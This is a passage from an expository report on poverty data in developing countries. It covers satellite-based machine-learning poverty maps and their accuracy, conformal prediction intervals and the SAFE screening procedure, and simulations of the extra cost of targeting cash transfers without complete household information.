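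### Poor countries with good statistics

Poverty only partly explains missing data. The World Bank scores national statistical systems from 0 to 100 on 51 indicators, including whether a country runs the main surveys, publishes the results and funds its statistical office. Richer countries tend to score higher, but Prinsloo and Stacy found that Burkina Faso, Senegal, Uzbekistan, the Philippines and Mexico perform as well as countries that are much richer. They attribute this to institutions, incentives and sustained investment.

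Poor countries may still need outside help. Burkina Faso, Senegal and the Philippines all appear in PRB's list of surveys disrupted by the end of US funding, so part of their good record may have depended on foreign money or expertise. Mexico has more clearly managed on its own, running its health and population surveys without DHS support since 1987, but it is much richer than Burkina Faso. Indonesia is now trying to build its own system with little outside funding by extending the economic surveys it already runs.

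These differences could help researchers separate the effect of measurement from the effect of income. They could compare equally poor countries whose statistics differ widely in quality, and see whether aid reaches more of the right people where the data are better. The Bank's index cannot show this, because it scores statistical systems and not what governments achieve with them. Even if aid did reach more of the right people in those countries, better data might not be the cause, since a government that runs good surveys may also run good clinics.

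### Whether better data would have changed decisions

Audits can show that data are absent, old or in conflict, but not that officials would have made better decisions with better data. Prinsloo and Stacy write that programmes targeting Nigerian households by poverty status would have missed millions of them, but that does not follow from an error in the national rate. The extrapolation implied about 77 million extremely poor people in 2022 and the new survey about 92 million, but Nigeria's emergency cash programme of 2021 reached only one million. Under either estimate, it would have run out of money long before it reached everyone. The national total matters more when it determines funding, for example if a donor divides its budget between countries by their number of poor people.

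Supporters of the DHS point to decisions that its data informed. Kenya used its 2022 survey in policies that contributed to special courts for gender-based violence, and Rwanda drew on its 2020 survey when it allowed teenage mothers to return to school. These cases show that governments use the surveys, but not what either government would have done without them or how much people's lives improved as a result.

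Old data can also give a government a reason to dismiss bad news. allAfrica's *Nigeria* reports that an official in the Nigerian presidency rejected a World Bank poverty estimate for 2025, saying that it came from a global model that relied on outdated data and that the last major household survey was from 2018/19. But the 2022/23 survey had already found more poverty. Newer measurements weaken this kind of objection but do not force anyone to act on them.

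In Nigeria, money and politics may now matter more than measurement. The World Bank's 2025 presentation describes the country's social registry, a list of poor and vulnerable households, as credible and wide in coverage. If that is right, the government already knows where to find many of the ultra-poor, people who could not meet their basic calorie needs even if they spent all their income on food. The Bank estimates that monthly payments to the ultra-poor would cost 19.1% of the 2024 deductions from the revenue shared by federal, state and local governments.

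## Satellite poverty maps tested against surveys and censuses

Surveys don't cover most villages, so researchers use satellite images to estimate poverty in those villages. They check their estimates against survey data from villages they kept out of the training data or, in a few countries, against a full census.

### How researchers make the maps

The labels usually come from the DHS. Researchers average the asset scores of the households in each cluster, often using the International Wealth Index. A household scores 0 on this index if it has none of the listed assets and 100 if it has all of them, including a television, a car, a flush toilet and at least three rooms.

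Next, researchers match each cluster to satellite images of the same place. The match is imprecise because survey staff shift the published coordinates to protect privacy. They move the points for rural clusters a random distance of up to 5 kilometres, or up to 10 in 1% of cases, as Pettersson and Daoud (2025) explain in *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping*. A typical image is 6.7 kilometres wide, so its edges are only about 3.4 kilometres from the published point, and some rural villages lie outside the image matched to them.

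A neural network then learns to estimate the label from the image. Such networks have millions of adjustable values, while a survey may supply only hundreds or thousands of labels, so researchers often start with a related task that has plenty of data. In 2016 Neal Jean and colleagues trained a network to predict night-time brightness from daytime images. They then used the visual features it had learned to estimate living standards in Africa, with fewer than 500 labelled places. After testing a network, researchers can apply it to every populated square on a map, including in countries without a recent survey.

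*Enhancing the KidSat Model* (Ip, Lam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results. Jean's team explained up to 75% of the variation in asset wealth across five African countries. In 2020 Christopher Yeh and colleagues used freely available images to explain about 70% across roughly 20,000 African villages. In 2022 Guanghua Chi and colleagues added data on mobile phone connectivity and mapped wealth in 135 low- and middle-income countries, in squares 2.4 kilometres wide.

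Results were much weaker in the places that matter most to aid agencies. The Center for Global Development pointed out that an early model trained in Malawi had an R² of only 0.19 in Nigeria. Near the global poverty line, R² for all countries combined fell to about 0.1. Daytime images predicted high consumption much better than low consumption.

### Why a high R² can hide large errors

In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) tested the method on about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries, surveyed between roughly 1990 and 2020. Their network used night-time lights and a series of daytime images of each place. They kept training and test neighbourhoods more than 9.5 kilometres apart so that no image covered parts of both. The R² was 0.75, near the top of the 0.56 to 0.76 range in eight earlier papers.

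They also calculated a 90% prediction interval for each neighbourhood, and the median interval was 28.7 points wide on the 100-point index. Centred on the average score, an interval that wide runs from 18.1 to 46.8 and includes about 40% of all the neighbourhoods in the data. Households in this range go from having basic floors and few durable goods at the lower end to having televisions and refrigerators at the upper end.

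An R² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the typical error is half as large as the typical difference between a neighbourhood and the average. Halving that error would require an R² of about 0.94. Pettersson and colleagues expect other maps with similar accuracy to have similarly wide intervals, though most published maps do not show them.

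The network's own intervals were too narrow. Its 90% intervals contained the measured value only 79.5% of the time. The researchers corrected them with conformal calibration, which uses a model's errors on known cases to set the width of its intervals:

1. They train the network on three-fifths of the neighbourhoods. For each place it gives a low estimate L and a high estimate U, meant to leave 5% of cases below and 5% above.
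2. They apply it to another fifth, the calibration set, and compare the interval with the measured value y. Each neighbourhood gets a score, the larger of L − y and y − U. The score is positive if the value falls outside the interval and negative if it falls inside.
3. They sort the scores and find the one that marks off the lowest 90%. With 99 calibration neighbourhoods, this is the 90th smallest score. Call it q.
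4. They change every new interval to run from L − q to U + q, and check the result on the remaining fifth.

This works if new neighbourhoods resemble the calibration ones, so that only chance determines where a new score ranks among the old ones. In the example, a new neighbourhood's score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than q. The argument holds for any model, but a bad one will have very wide intervals. After calibration, the intervals in the African test contained the measured value 90.0% of the time.

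The guarantee holds only on average across all neighbourhoods, so intervals could contain the true value 97% of the time in towns and much less often in remote villages. It also fails if the calibration data are out of date. Pettersson and colleagues published a map of the whole continent for 2021 with an interval for each square, but they call those intervals descriptive because the older survey clusters do not represent the 2021 map.

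The intervals are wide partly because they have to cover the survey's average for a neighbourhood, which is noisy. An interval for the neighbourhood's true wealth could be narrower.

### Using the map to decide where to survey

An aid agency often needs to know only whether a place is below a cut-off. Pettersson and colleagues set a cut-off of 20 points and compared several ways of classifying neighbourhoods. One used only the network's best estimate, while the others used intervals and left a neighbourhood undecided if its interval included the cut-off.

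The standard calibrated intervals were so wide that they left two-thirds of neighbourhoods unclassified. The researchers developed a version for cut-offs that calibrates the lower end of the interval on neighbourhoods known to be poor and the upper end on neighbourhoods known to be better off. This lets the agency choose each error rate separately. With both set at 5%, the method classified more than twice as many neighbourhoods as the standard intervals did.

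| Method | Poor neighbourhoods wrongly placed above the cut-off | Better-off neighbourhoods wrongly placed below it | Share classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate only | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Standard calibrated interval | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Interval calibrated for the cut-off | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

They then built an aid procedure called SAFE, short for Screen And Follow up with Error control. The agency first sets the maximum share of eligible neighbourhoods it is willing to miss. SAFE excludes places whose intervals lie entirely above the cut-off, gives aid directly to those whose intervals lie entirely below it, and sends surveyors to the rest. Surveying more places reduces the aid wasted on ineligible ones but leaves less money to give. SAFE tries different balances on the calibration data and picks the one that leaves the most aid for each eligible neighbourhood.

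The researchers simulated this in 17 countries with recent surveys, using networks trained only on other countries and treating the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods as eligible. At every permitted exclusion rate from 0 to 30%, SAFE delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood, on average, than surveying everywhere or dividing the money equally. As the permitted rate rose, the results approached those of an agency that knew in advance which neighbourhoods were eligible.

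The size of this advantage depends on the assumed budget. The total budget was 100 units of money per neighbourhood, the same as the cost of a survey, so surveying everywhere would leave nothing to give. Dividing the budget equally would give each neighbourhood 100, and perfect information would allow about 400 for each eligible one. If the budget were ten times as large, surveying everywhere would leave about 3,600 per eligible neighbourhood, compared with 4,000 under perfect information. No map could then improve on the full survey by more than about 11%. Satellite maps are most useful when surveys would take a large share of the budget.

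SAFE also needs ground truth, both to calibrate the intervals and to settle the undecided cases. Pettersson and colleagues recommend paying for a small, recent survey in each region where an agency uses the method. The simulation treated a neighbourhood just above the cut-off the same as a rich one and did not address which households within a neighbourhood should receive the money.

### Tests against censuses

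Corral Rodas, Henderson and Segovia Juarez (2023), in *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning*, avoided testing maps against noisy survey averages by treating a very large 2015 Mexican survey as a complete census. This gave them a "true" poverty rate for each municipality. They then drew 500 samples from the large survey, treated each as a smaller survey, and used it to estimate the rates.

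The researchers ran the same algorithm, which combines many small decision trees, on different sets of inputs. With municipal averages from the census, its estimates rivalled the traditional poverty maps that the World Bank makes from individual census records. With only publicly available geographic data, the estimates were poor and did no better than traditional methods at selecting places for aid. Since the algorithm was the same each time, the difference came from the inputs. The test does not show how well satellite images can do, because the researchers used ready-made geographic data instead of training a neural network on raw images.

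The World Bank's *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?* explains why the usual R² can also lead researchers to choose the wrong map. A measure based on correlation is unaffected by any constant error. If a map overstated every municipality's poverty rate by ten percentage points, its correlation with the true rates would not change, but an agency using it would greatly overestimate the number of poor people.

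*How accurate is a poverty map based on remote sensing data?* (van der Weide, Blankespoor and colleagues, 2024) compares two poverty maps of Malawi, one made from a household survey and the 2008 census, and the other from the same survey and satellite data. The maps show the same broad pattern of poverty, but their estimates differ markedly in some places. Van der Weide and colleagues call the findings encouraging, although that judgement depends partly on the criteria used. The comparison measures what the satellite map loses without a census, but the census-based map also consists of model estimates, so a disagreement does not prove that the satellite estimate is wrong.

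The Sri Lankan study by Algama and colleagues, published in September 2026, covered 13,985 small administrative divisions. Its best models combined satellite data with mobile phone records and found 83% of the poorest quarter of divisions, as ranked by the 2012 census asset index. Choosing the divisions with the least light at night found 45%, and choosing at random would find 25%.

Accuracy varied with the distance between training and test areas. When the researchers split the small divisions at random, many test areas had close neighbours in the training data, and the model found 87% of the poorest quarter. Holding out whole groups of neighbouring divisions reduced this to 83%. When they held out entire provinces, the model found 94% in the wealthy Western Province but only 46% in the Northern Province, one of the country's poorest regions, which had been through a civil war. A national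 average would have hidden this failure.

Poor areas were also harder to identify when they were smaller. The combined model identified 86% of the 25 poorest larger divisions, but only 55% of the 100 poorest small ones. Satellite data alone identified 69% and 44%, and phone data alone 67% and 34%. Some of the scores may be too high, because the researchers could not rule out that labels from the test areas had influenced the image features during training. All of these scores measure agreement with the asset index, which itself misses eight of the 25 divisions that are poorest by consumption.

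The Sri Lankan results illustrate how a map's useful resolution, the scale at which its estimates are still accurate, may be much coarser than its squares. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Poverty Mapping*, a review of the field.

### Errors in poor, rural and urban areas

Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, studied estimates for unsurveyed areas in East Africa and found that models overestimated welfare in poor regions, rural areas and places whose economies depended on a single sector. The models tended to underestimate it in wealthier, urban and more diversified places. Models that took account of location were more accurate overall but barely reduced the errors where they were largest.

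Some of this happens because models reduce error by pulling uncertain estimates toward the average, which tends to make very poor places look better off than they are. Better calibration cannot remove this error without new information about which places are the poorest.

A bias against rural areas as a group is easier to correct, because officials often know which places are rural. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, studied this bias in ten countries, including Nigeria, India, Mexico and the United States. They measured how closely the maps' ranking of places by wealth matched the real ranking. Scores for whole countries were between 0.71 and 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match, but in every country the score was substantially lower within urban areas, within rural areas or within both. Much of the maps' apparent accuracy probably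 came from distinguishing towns from countryside, since towns are richer on average and easy to recognise in satellite images.

The researchers then simulated an aid programme for the poorest 20% of places. In eight countries, including Nigeria and India, rural areas' share of the aid was 1 to 5 percentage points smaller when the programme used the maps instead of survey measurements. In the Philippines and the United States, where wealth was less closely tied to living in a town, the rural share was 2 to 3 points larger, and the maps missed some of the urban poor.

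Setting separate cut-offs for urban and rural areas brought the allocations close to those based on the surveys. Another correction, shifting each group's average to match the training data, often helped but could make the results worse in countries where the map already missed the urban poor. Both corrections required reliable records of which places were urban. When Aiken and colleagues used satellite images to guess this instead, the bias generally remained.

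Predictions are also less accurate for places that differ from their surroundings. In Sri Lanka, prediction errors were 10.8% higher in the third of divisions whose wealth differed most from that of their neighbours than in the third that differed least. Algama and colleagues added features showing how each division's satellite data differed from those nearby, but accuracy hardly changed. A poor settlement surrounded by richer ones is therefore easy to miss, and more data on the surrounding area may not help.

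### Tracking change over time

A map that ranks places well can still be bad at showing whether they are getting poorer. Suppose neighbourhood wealth has a standard deviation of 20 points and the map's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives an R² of 0.75. Suppose also that real changes over five years have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors in the two years are independent, the error in the estimated change has a standard deviation of about 14 points, nearly three times as large as that of the real changes.

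If a map overestimates a village's wealth in both years, the errors partly cancel when the change is calculated. But in this example, the errors in the two years would need a correlation above 0.875 for the error in the estimated change to be smaller than the typical real change. A high R² for a single year is therefore weak evidence that a map can detect a crisis. The Afghan models described earlier failed for a related reason. Families kept the same houses while their consumption fell.

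Researchers also have little data to test estimates of change. Burke and colleagues note that few surveys reliably return to the same places, and that the link between what is visible from above and economic well-being may change. If a network uses roads to predict wealth, a new road will raise its estimate of a village's wealth even if nobody there has gained anything. An analyst using the map to study the benefits of roads would then find a benefit whether or not there was one.

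Satellites can detect change when a programme visibly alters buildings. Burke and colleagues describe a study of a randomised cash transfer programme in Kenya in which the researcher used a neural network to estimate housing quality from high-resolution images and compared the estimates with a ground survey. Satellite images can show a new roof bought with a grant but may miss spending on food.

### Whether images, models or labels limit accuracy

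A shortage of images is unlikely to be the main limit. Burke and colleagues found that by 2019 satellites were photographing places in Africa several times a week at a resolution of 1 to 5 metres, compared with several times a year in 2010. But even a large number of images can lack the necessary information. In the Mexican test, the same algorithm did far better with census averages than with public geographic data, which shows how much the inputs matter.

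Better models also help when the labels stay the same. Merfeld and Newhouse (2023) tested a traditional linear model and three machine-learning methods on the same geographic data and compared the results with full censuses in four countries. All three machine-learning methods beat the linear model. Pettersson and colleagues' network reached an R² of 0.75 on their African data, compared with 0.65, 0.67 and 0.69 for standard image networks trained on the same data. It left 25% of the variation unexplained, compared with 31% for the best standard network. Their network had first learned to fill in hidden parts of images from about 300,000 unlabelled locations, so the gain may not come from its design alone.

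Ip and colleagues made similar gains in estimating the share of children in severe deprivation in 16 African countries. Screening out cloudy and damaged images and reorganising the survey variables used in training reduced the average error from 21.7 to 19.8 percentage points. Adding each cluster's location and a better final prediction method reduced it to 17.6. In a separate comparison with the same images and location data, changing only the final prediction method reduced the error from 20.3 to 18.3 points. But the test clusters came from the same surveys as the training clusters, so location may have let the model use survey results from nearby places. That would not be possible in a country without a survey.

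Newer satellite foundation models have not yet brought a clear jump in accuracy. These models learn from large amounts of imagery and turn each place into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, which researchers can reuse for many tasks. Pettersson and Daoud trained small networks on 64-number embeddings from Google's AlphaEarth, using about 16,600 clusters from 37 surveys. The simplest network had an R² of 0.55 on surveys held out of training, and one that also used information about nearby settlements reached 0.57.

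These scores are not directly comparable with the 0.75 for the larger African study, which used more labels, night-time lights and a different test. The embeddings described only the land within 500 metres of the published coordinates, and the privacy shift moves about nine in ten rural clusters further than that. Pettersson and Daoud tried spreading each label over the settlements where the interviewers might have been, but R² fell to between 0.41 and 0.47. They suspect their list of settlements was incomplete. The clearest benefit of the embeddings was that they reduced the data from an estimated 51.5 gigabytes to 45.6 megabytes.

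Burke and colleagues argued in their review that labels were perhaps the largest constraint on model development. They also found that random noise did less damage in training labels than in test labels. In a simulation with wealth data from thousands of African villages, they added errors to the coordinates, the household samples and the reported possessions. Models trained on the noisy labels still did well when tested against the original labels, but seemed to do worse when tested against equally noisy ones.

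A study of maize fields in Uganda found the same thing with real measurements. Satellite estimates had an R² of 0.25 against harvests from small sample plots but agreed much better with the harvests of whole fields, so the noisy labels had made the model look worse than it was. Burke and colleagues conclude that satellite estimates can sometimes match or beat traditional measurements. Three of the review's four authors had co-founded a company that sells such estimates, although the Ugandan comparison directly supports their view. Their argument applies to random noise, not to systematic errors of the kind found in Mexico and East Africa.

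Labels for consumption are a more serious problem. Tennant, Ru and colleagues note in *Microlevel structural poverty estimates for southern and eastern Africa* that satellite methods have been less successful at predicting consumption poverty than asset wealth. Burke and colleagues suggest that this is partly because consumption data are noisier and very few public datasets include locations. Consumption may also leave fewer traces visible from above. More labels would help with the first two problems but would not make consumption more visible.

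Adding labels to the same model and testing it on the same places would show how much the number of labels matters. Burke and colleagues did this for maize yields, and accuracy rose quickly up to about 30 to 50 labelled fields, then levelled off. But those models used a few simple measures of plant growth, and poverty is much harder to recognise. Algama and colleagues propose a similar test for poverty maps, with increasing numbers of training areas, but have not run it. Ip and colleagues nearly doubled their number of clusters by adding countries, and the average error fell to 16.6 points, but the added countries also changed the test. Gary Watmough, who led a study of poverty maps, says in the University of Edinburgh's *Using Earth Observation and Machine Learning for poverty mapping* that more and better training data are needed but "prohibitively expensive".

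Accuracy has risen since 2016, but the improvement seems to have slowed. In the comparison by Pettersson and colleagues, R² was 0.56 for Jean's 2016 study, 0.67 for Yeh's in 2020 and 0.76 for a 2023 model that used images from several years. The results from 2024 to 2026 are between 0.67 and 0.75. The studies used different data and tests, so the trend is only rough. They used specialised image models, and none tested whether the much stronger general-purpose AI systems of 2026 could do better.

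It is unclear how much the maps can still improve. If the survey averages were 80% reliable, an R² of 0.75 against them would mean about 0.94 against true wealth, leaving the best maps little room to improve. If the averages were 95% reliable, the true figure would be about 0.79, and better images or models could still help a lot. Burke and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of very accurate measurements just for testing, which requires far fewer places than training does. These measurements would show whether the remaining error lies in the maps or in the surveys used to judge them.

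## Simulations that price missing household information

Researchers can use a policy simulation to work out how much money a finance ministry will waste because it lacks household information, which can't be read directly from a ten-point error on an asset index. They take a survey that measured each household's consumption and hide those figures from an algorithm, which then allocates simulated cash transfers using only traits that an official could observe. The researchers then use the hidden figures to count who is still poor. They calculate the cost of the missing information as the difference between what this program costs and what a planner who knew everyone's consumption from the start would spend.

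### How the simulations work

A planner with perfect information would give each poor household exactly what it needs to reach the poverty line. Ending poverty would then cost the sum of all the shortfalls, which economists call the poverty gap. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) puts the world's poverty gap in 2023 at only about 0.08% of global GDP. No government can pay out money this precisely, because consumption surveys typically cover 0.001% to 0.01% of a country's people.

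Many governments use a proxy means test instead. Statisticians use a survey to find traits that predict consumption, such as roofing material or the number of children. Officials record those traits for every household, and a formula uses them to predict its consumption. Households whose predicted consumption is below a cut-off receive a fixed grant, and the rest receive nothing. Mexico, Pakistan and Colombia have used such tests, but the tests misclassify many households. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* cites average error rates for a basic test in nine African countries of about 72% for leaving out poor households and 37% for including households that were not poor.

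A programme can also vary the amount it pays. Sahoo and colleagues trained neural networks to choose payments that shrink the poverty gap as much as possible for a given budget. Consider a group of households with identical traits. An extra dollar for each of them reduces the poverty gap only through those still below the line. The next dollar therefore does most good in the group with the largest share still poor, and the best policy adds money until that share is equal in every group that receives anything. The payment to households with traits x is

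t(x) = c − q(x), or zero if q(x) is above c

Here c is the poverty line, and q(x) is the consumption level that separates the poorest few percent of the group from the rest. The planner chooses what share of the group to leave below the poverty line, and a smaller share requires a larger payment to everyone in the group.

Suppose 100 people look identical to the planner. Ten live on $1.15 a day, 20 on $1.65, and the other 70 on more than the poverty line of $2.15. With perfect information, the planner would pay $1.00 to each of the ten and $0.50 to each of the 20, or $20 a day in total. Without it, the planner has to pay all 100 people $1.00 to be sure of ending poverty, which costs $100 a day. If the planner left the poorest ten below the line, it could pay everyone $0.50 instead, for a total of $50 a day.

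### The cost of ending extreme poverty in 34 countries

Sahoo and colleagues ran the simulation on surveys from 34 countries that are home to 76% of the world's extreme poor, defined as people living on less than $2.15 a day at 2017 prices, adjusted for price differences between countries. In each country, they trained the algorithm on 60% of the surveyed households, using between 40 and 420 traits per household, and tested it on the other 40%. To avoid tuning their methods to the test data, they tried different approaches on Malawi's survey and then committed to a written plan.

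Reducing the poverty rate to 1% in every country, from 13% overall, would cost $211 billion a year. This is about four times the $52 billion it would cost with perfect information, so the missing information adds about $159 billion a year. The last four costs in this table are calculated from percentages that Sahoo and colleagues report.

| What determines the payments | Cost per year | Multiple of the cost with perfect information |
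|---|---|---|
| Every household's actual consumption | $52 billion | 1 |
| Observable traits, with varying amounts | $211 billion | 4.0 |
| Observable traits, with one grant size per country | $293 billion | 5.6 |
| Region and urban or rural location only | $306 billion | 5.8 |
| Same payment to everyone in a country, just large enough to reach the 1% target | $370 billion | 7.0 |
| Universal basic income at the poverty line | $1,110 billion | 21 |

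The equal payment is a fairer benchmark than the universal basic income because it has the same 1% target, while the universal basic income would end extreme poverty completely. Compared with the equal payment, targeting with perfect information would save $318 billion a year, and targeting on observable traits would save half that, $159 billion.

The multiple ranges from 1.3 to 14.7 across countries and tends to be highest where few people are poor. In India, where the survey found 2.3% of people in extreme poverty, finding them is difficult, but the targeted policy would cost less than 0.5% of GDP. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, where 84% were poor, most payments would reach a poor household however badly officials chose recipients, but the policy would cost 55% of GDP, and in Burundi 89%. Missing information therefore raises costs most, in relative terms, in the countries that can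 best afford to pay, while the poorest countries lack money more than they lack information.

The last reductions in poverty are the most expensive. In Togo, policies that reduced poverty only slightly sent 20% or less of their money to people who did not need it. That share rose as the target became more ambitious, and reaching every poor household would require something close to a universal basic income.

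The fourfold figure depends on which countries are included. It was 5.4 in an October 2025 draft covering 19 countries and 5.5 in a working paper from the same year covering 23. The 95% confidence interval for the current estimate, $207 billion to $215 billion, reflects only sampling error in the test households. The poverty line matters far more. At the World Bank's newer line of $3.00 a day, the cost rises by 64% to $347 billion.

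### How much of the gap better AI could close

Better algorithms have already saved money, more by improving how payments are set than by better predicting who is poor. Using a single grant size costs 39% more than varying the amount based on the same traits. With the best single grant size for each country, an ordinary proxy means test based on a simple linear method did about as well as a neural network that also had to use one grant size, and did better for the most ambitious targets.

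There is still room for improvement. In Togo, the algorithm gave a few households more than $2 per person a day, although almost nobody in the data needed that much. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* tested a rule that accounts for the uncertainty in each prediction. With the same linear predictions and budget, it reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as the standard rule, which treats predictions as exact. Measured by how close households ended up to the poverty line, the new rule achieved 24.5% of the improvement possible with perfect information, compared with 14.6% for the standard rule and 20.7% for the standard rule with a more flexible machine-learning predictor.

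More training data would also help only a little. When Sahoo and colleagues removed 10% of it, costs rose by 1%. Even if each further 10% increase in data reduced costs by another 1%, which is optimistic, doubling the size of every survey would save about 7%, or $15 billion a year, which is less than a tenth of the gap. Larger surveys would still be an excellent investment, since the researchers estimate that a 10% increase in size would cost tens of millions of dollars and, if it reduced costs by 1%, would save about $3 billion a year worldwide.

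Richer traits might save more, but probably not if they resemble those already in use. The algorithm performed about as well with far fewer traits, which suggests that much of the information in the long lists is repeated. Satellite data, a different kind of information, helped modestly in Togo, where the researchers could match it to each household's exact location. Adding satellite features to the survey traits reduced the cost by 6%. Using satellite features alone raised the cost by 18%, though this was still 24% less than the cost of paying everyone in Togo the same amount.

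Satellite targeting saves little money by avoiding household visits. A questionnaire recording each household's traits would cost about $8 per household, or $16 million for Togo's roughly two million households, and would reduce the transfers needed by $272 million. A full consumption interview costs about $416 per household, so interviewing all of them would cost more than $800 million, over half of the $1.5 billion in transfers. Officials would also have to repeat the interviews, because households often move in and out of poverty.

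Even free interviews would not give the planner perfect information, because families would have a reason to understate their consumption. In the earlier Afghan test, families had nothing to gain from lying about whether they had recently eaten meat or sugar. If the answer decided who received a grant, anyone could falsely say no, and officials could hardly check. Sahoo and colleagues therefore left out traits that are hard to verify, including skipped meals, income and mobile phone ownership. They also excluded ethnicity, religion and caste for ethical and political reasons.

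This part of the gap is difficult for AI to close because the family knows what it consumed but gains by hiding it, and a better model based on roofs and schooling cannot recover everything it hides. It is less clear how much households would distort their answers. Sahoo and colleagues cite a nationwide experiment in Indonesia that found little evidence that eligibility rules changed what people chose to consume. But a false answer to a question nobody can check requires no sacrifice from a family, unlike a change in what it buys.

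The simulations do not show how much of the $159 billion comes from learning error and how much is irreducible. The small gains from more data and more complex predictors suggest that much of it is irreducible with these traits. None of the simulations used the general-purpose AI systems of late 2026, which might find a better rule or identify an overlooked trait that officials can check.

### Reaching more people or predicting better

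A ministry with extra money could buy better information, or it could give more grants using the information it has. Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two with the prediction-access ratio:

prediction-access ratio = marginal value of reaching more people / marginal value of better prediction

If the ratio is above 1, a small increase in access does more good than an equally small improvement in prediction. Since the two may cost different amounts, expanding access is the better investment when the ratio is larger than the cost of the increase in access divided by the cost of the improvement in prediction.

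*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) applies the ratio to programmes that try to reach the people in greatest need. Its basic model assumes that outcomes and prediction errors both follow a bell curve. Suppose 200 of 1,000 households are poor, the ministry can afford 100 grants, and its predictions have an R² of 0.25. In the model, about 51 of the grants go to poor households. Ten more grants would reach about four more poor households, while raising R² to 0.26 with the original 100 grants would reach about 0.8 more, so the ratio is about 5. If each grant costs $100, ten more cost $1,000, so raising R² by 0.01 is the better use of money only if it costs less than about $200.

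Now suppose the ministry has no predictions and draws the recipients by lottery. About 20 of the 100 grants go to poor households, and ten more grants would reach two more poor households. Choosing the 100 recipients with even very weak predictions, with an R² of 0.01, would reach about five more. The ratio is now 0.4, so the predictions would help more than the extra grants.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe prediction as "a first and last-mile effort". Improving it has the greatest marginal value when R² is close to zero, or when R² is close to 1 and the number of places matches the number of people in need. In between, expanding access usually adds more value. They proved that the ratio of access's marginal value to prediction's is at least 1 when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and the programme has no more places than the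 group has members. By their account, most current systems have an R² of about 0.2, within this range.

Perdomo's original analysis concerned programmes that aim for the largest total benefit. When a programme can serve only a small share of the population, the ratio is roughly the square root of R², divided by that share, for equal steps in R² and the share served. With an R² of 0.04 and places for 1% of people, it is about 20. Better predictions only improve the choice of who gets the few existing places, whereas every new place helps another person. The result assumes that most people would benefit, that the planner knows the costs, and that the predictions concern how much each person would gain. It does not apply to cases such as invasive medical examinations, where predictions can also protect people from harm.

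To test the theory outside the bell-curve model, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues used records of 553,980 periods of unemployment in Germany. Their best model predicted how long people would stay unemployed with an R² of 0.15. Expanding access was more valuable than improving prediction across a wide range of programme sizes. A decision tree simple enough to fit on one sheet of paper identified only 1% to 8% fewer of the people at highest risk than the best model did. The study covered jobseekers in a rich country with excellent records, so the exact figures may not apply to poverty programmes.

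Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) applied the question to poverty in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, using a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. They assumed that a short household questionnaire costs $13 and a cash transfer $100. Improving prediction meant collecting the questionnaire from more households. In low- and middle-income countries, the median registry of such questionnaires covers only 21% of households, and a programme cannot assess the rest individually.

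The best way to divide the budget between questionnaires and transfers depended on the planner's goal. If the goal was to reach as many poor households as possible, an extra transfer did much more good than an extra questionnaire but cost about eight times as much. In a typical programme, with data on 20% of households and transfers for 5%, these differences balanced, so extra money did about as much good spent on either. As the budget grew, the best plan was to expand both together.

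The researchers then used a measure of welfare that gives more weight to the poorest. Under their assumptions, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone living on $1 a day as to someone living on $2. This made it much more important to tell poor households apart, and the best plan spent much of the initial budget on data collection. Choosing between these goals is a value judgement that better data or better AI cannot settle.

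In the simulation for Togo, a questionnaire saved 17 times what it cost. That result differs from these findings mainly because of the size of the payments. To reach the 1% target, Togo's programme would pay an average of about $750 a year per household in the country, so an $8 questionnaire is cheap by comparison. In Ethiopia, the questionnaire cost 13% of a single transfer. In the SAFE simulations of satellite maps, surveying every neighbourhood would have used up the entire budget. A programme that can afford larger payments should be willing to spend more on deciding who gets them.

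### A price that only some countries can pay

The simulations are better evidence that missing household information raises the cost of ending poverty than that it makes ending poverty impossible. With enough money, a planner can reduce poverty to 1% by using households' observable traits to target payments. With no information about individual households, the planner can still do so by paying everyone, but the money is then less precisely targeted at the poor.

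When the budget is fixed, a higher price means that more people stay poor. Sahoo and colleagues extrapolate their results to the whole world and estimate that, with realistic information, reducing extreme poverty to 1% would cost $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of global GDP. That is well above the $223 billion in foreign aid that the rich countries of the OECD gave in 2023, and aid has since fallen sharply. With perfect information, the 2023 aid would have more than covered the cost, because the world's poverty gap was only about $86 billion.

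Current programmes fall far short of this scale. Sahoo and colleagues tested a grant equal to 20% of poor people's average consumption, similar to those in two well-known programmes in Mexico and Pakistan. Such grants were too small to lift more than a few households over the poverty line, so they could not reduce poverty very far at any budget, even with better information.

The simulations also assume that the money is new and reaches people. If a government paid for the transfers by cutting clinics or food aid, some households would lose what they gained. Registration usually costs $1 to $3 per household, and payment fees are often 1% to 3% of the amount sent, or less, but these figures come from countries with working systems. A country without identity records or a way to pay people would first have to build them. The estimates also leave out the effects of so much foreign money on exchange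 rates and the extra local business that cash transfers can create.

The simulations estimate the cost of missing information about individual households in countries that already have a consumption survey. To be included, a country generally needed published survey data expected to cover at least 1,000 extremely poor households. Some of the surveys were old, such as Sudan's from 2009 and Yemen's from 2014. The researchers estimated what the policy would have cost in the year of each survey, using household traits and consumption measured at the same time. They warn that a rule trained on one year's data would be less accurate in later years, because poverty fluctuates.

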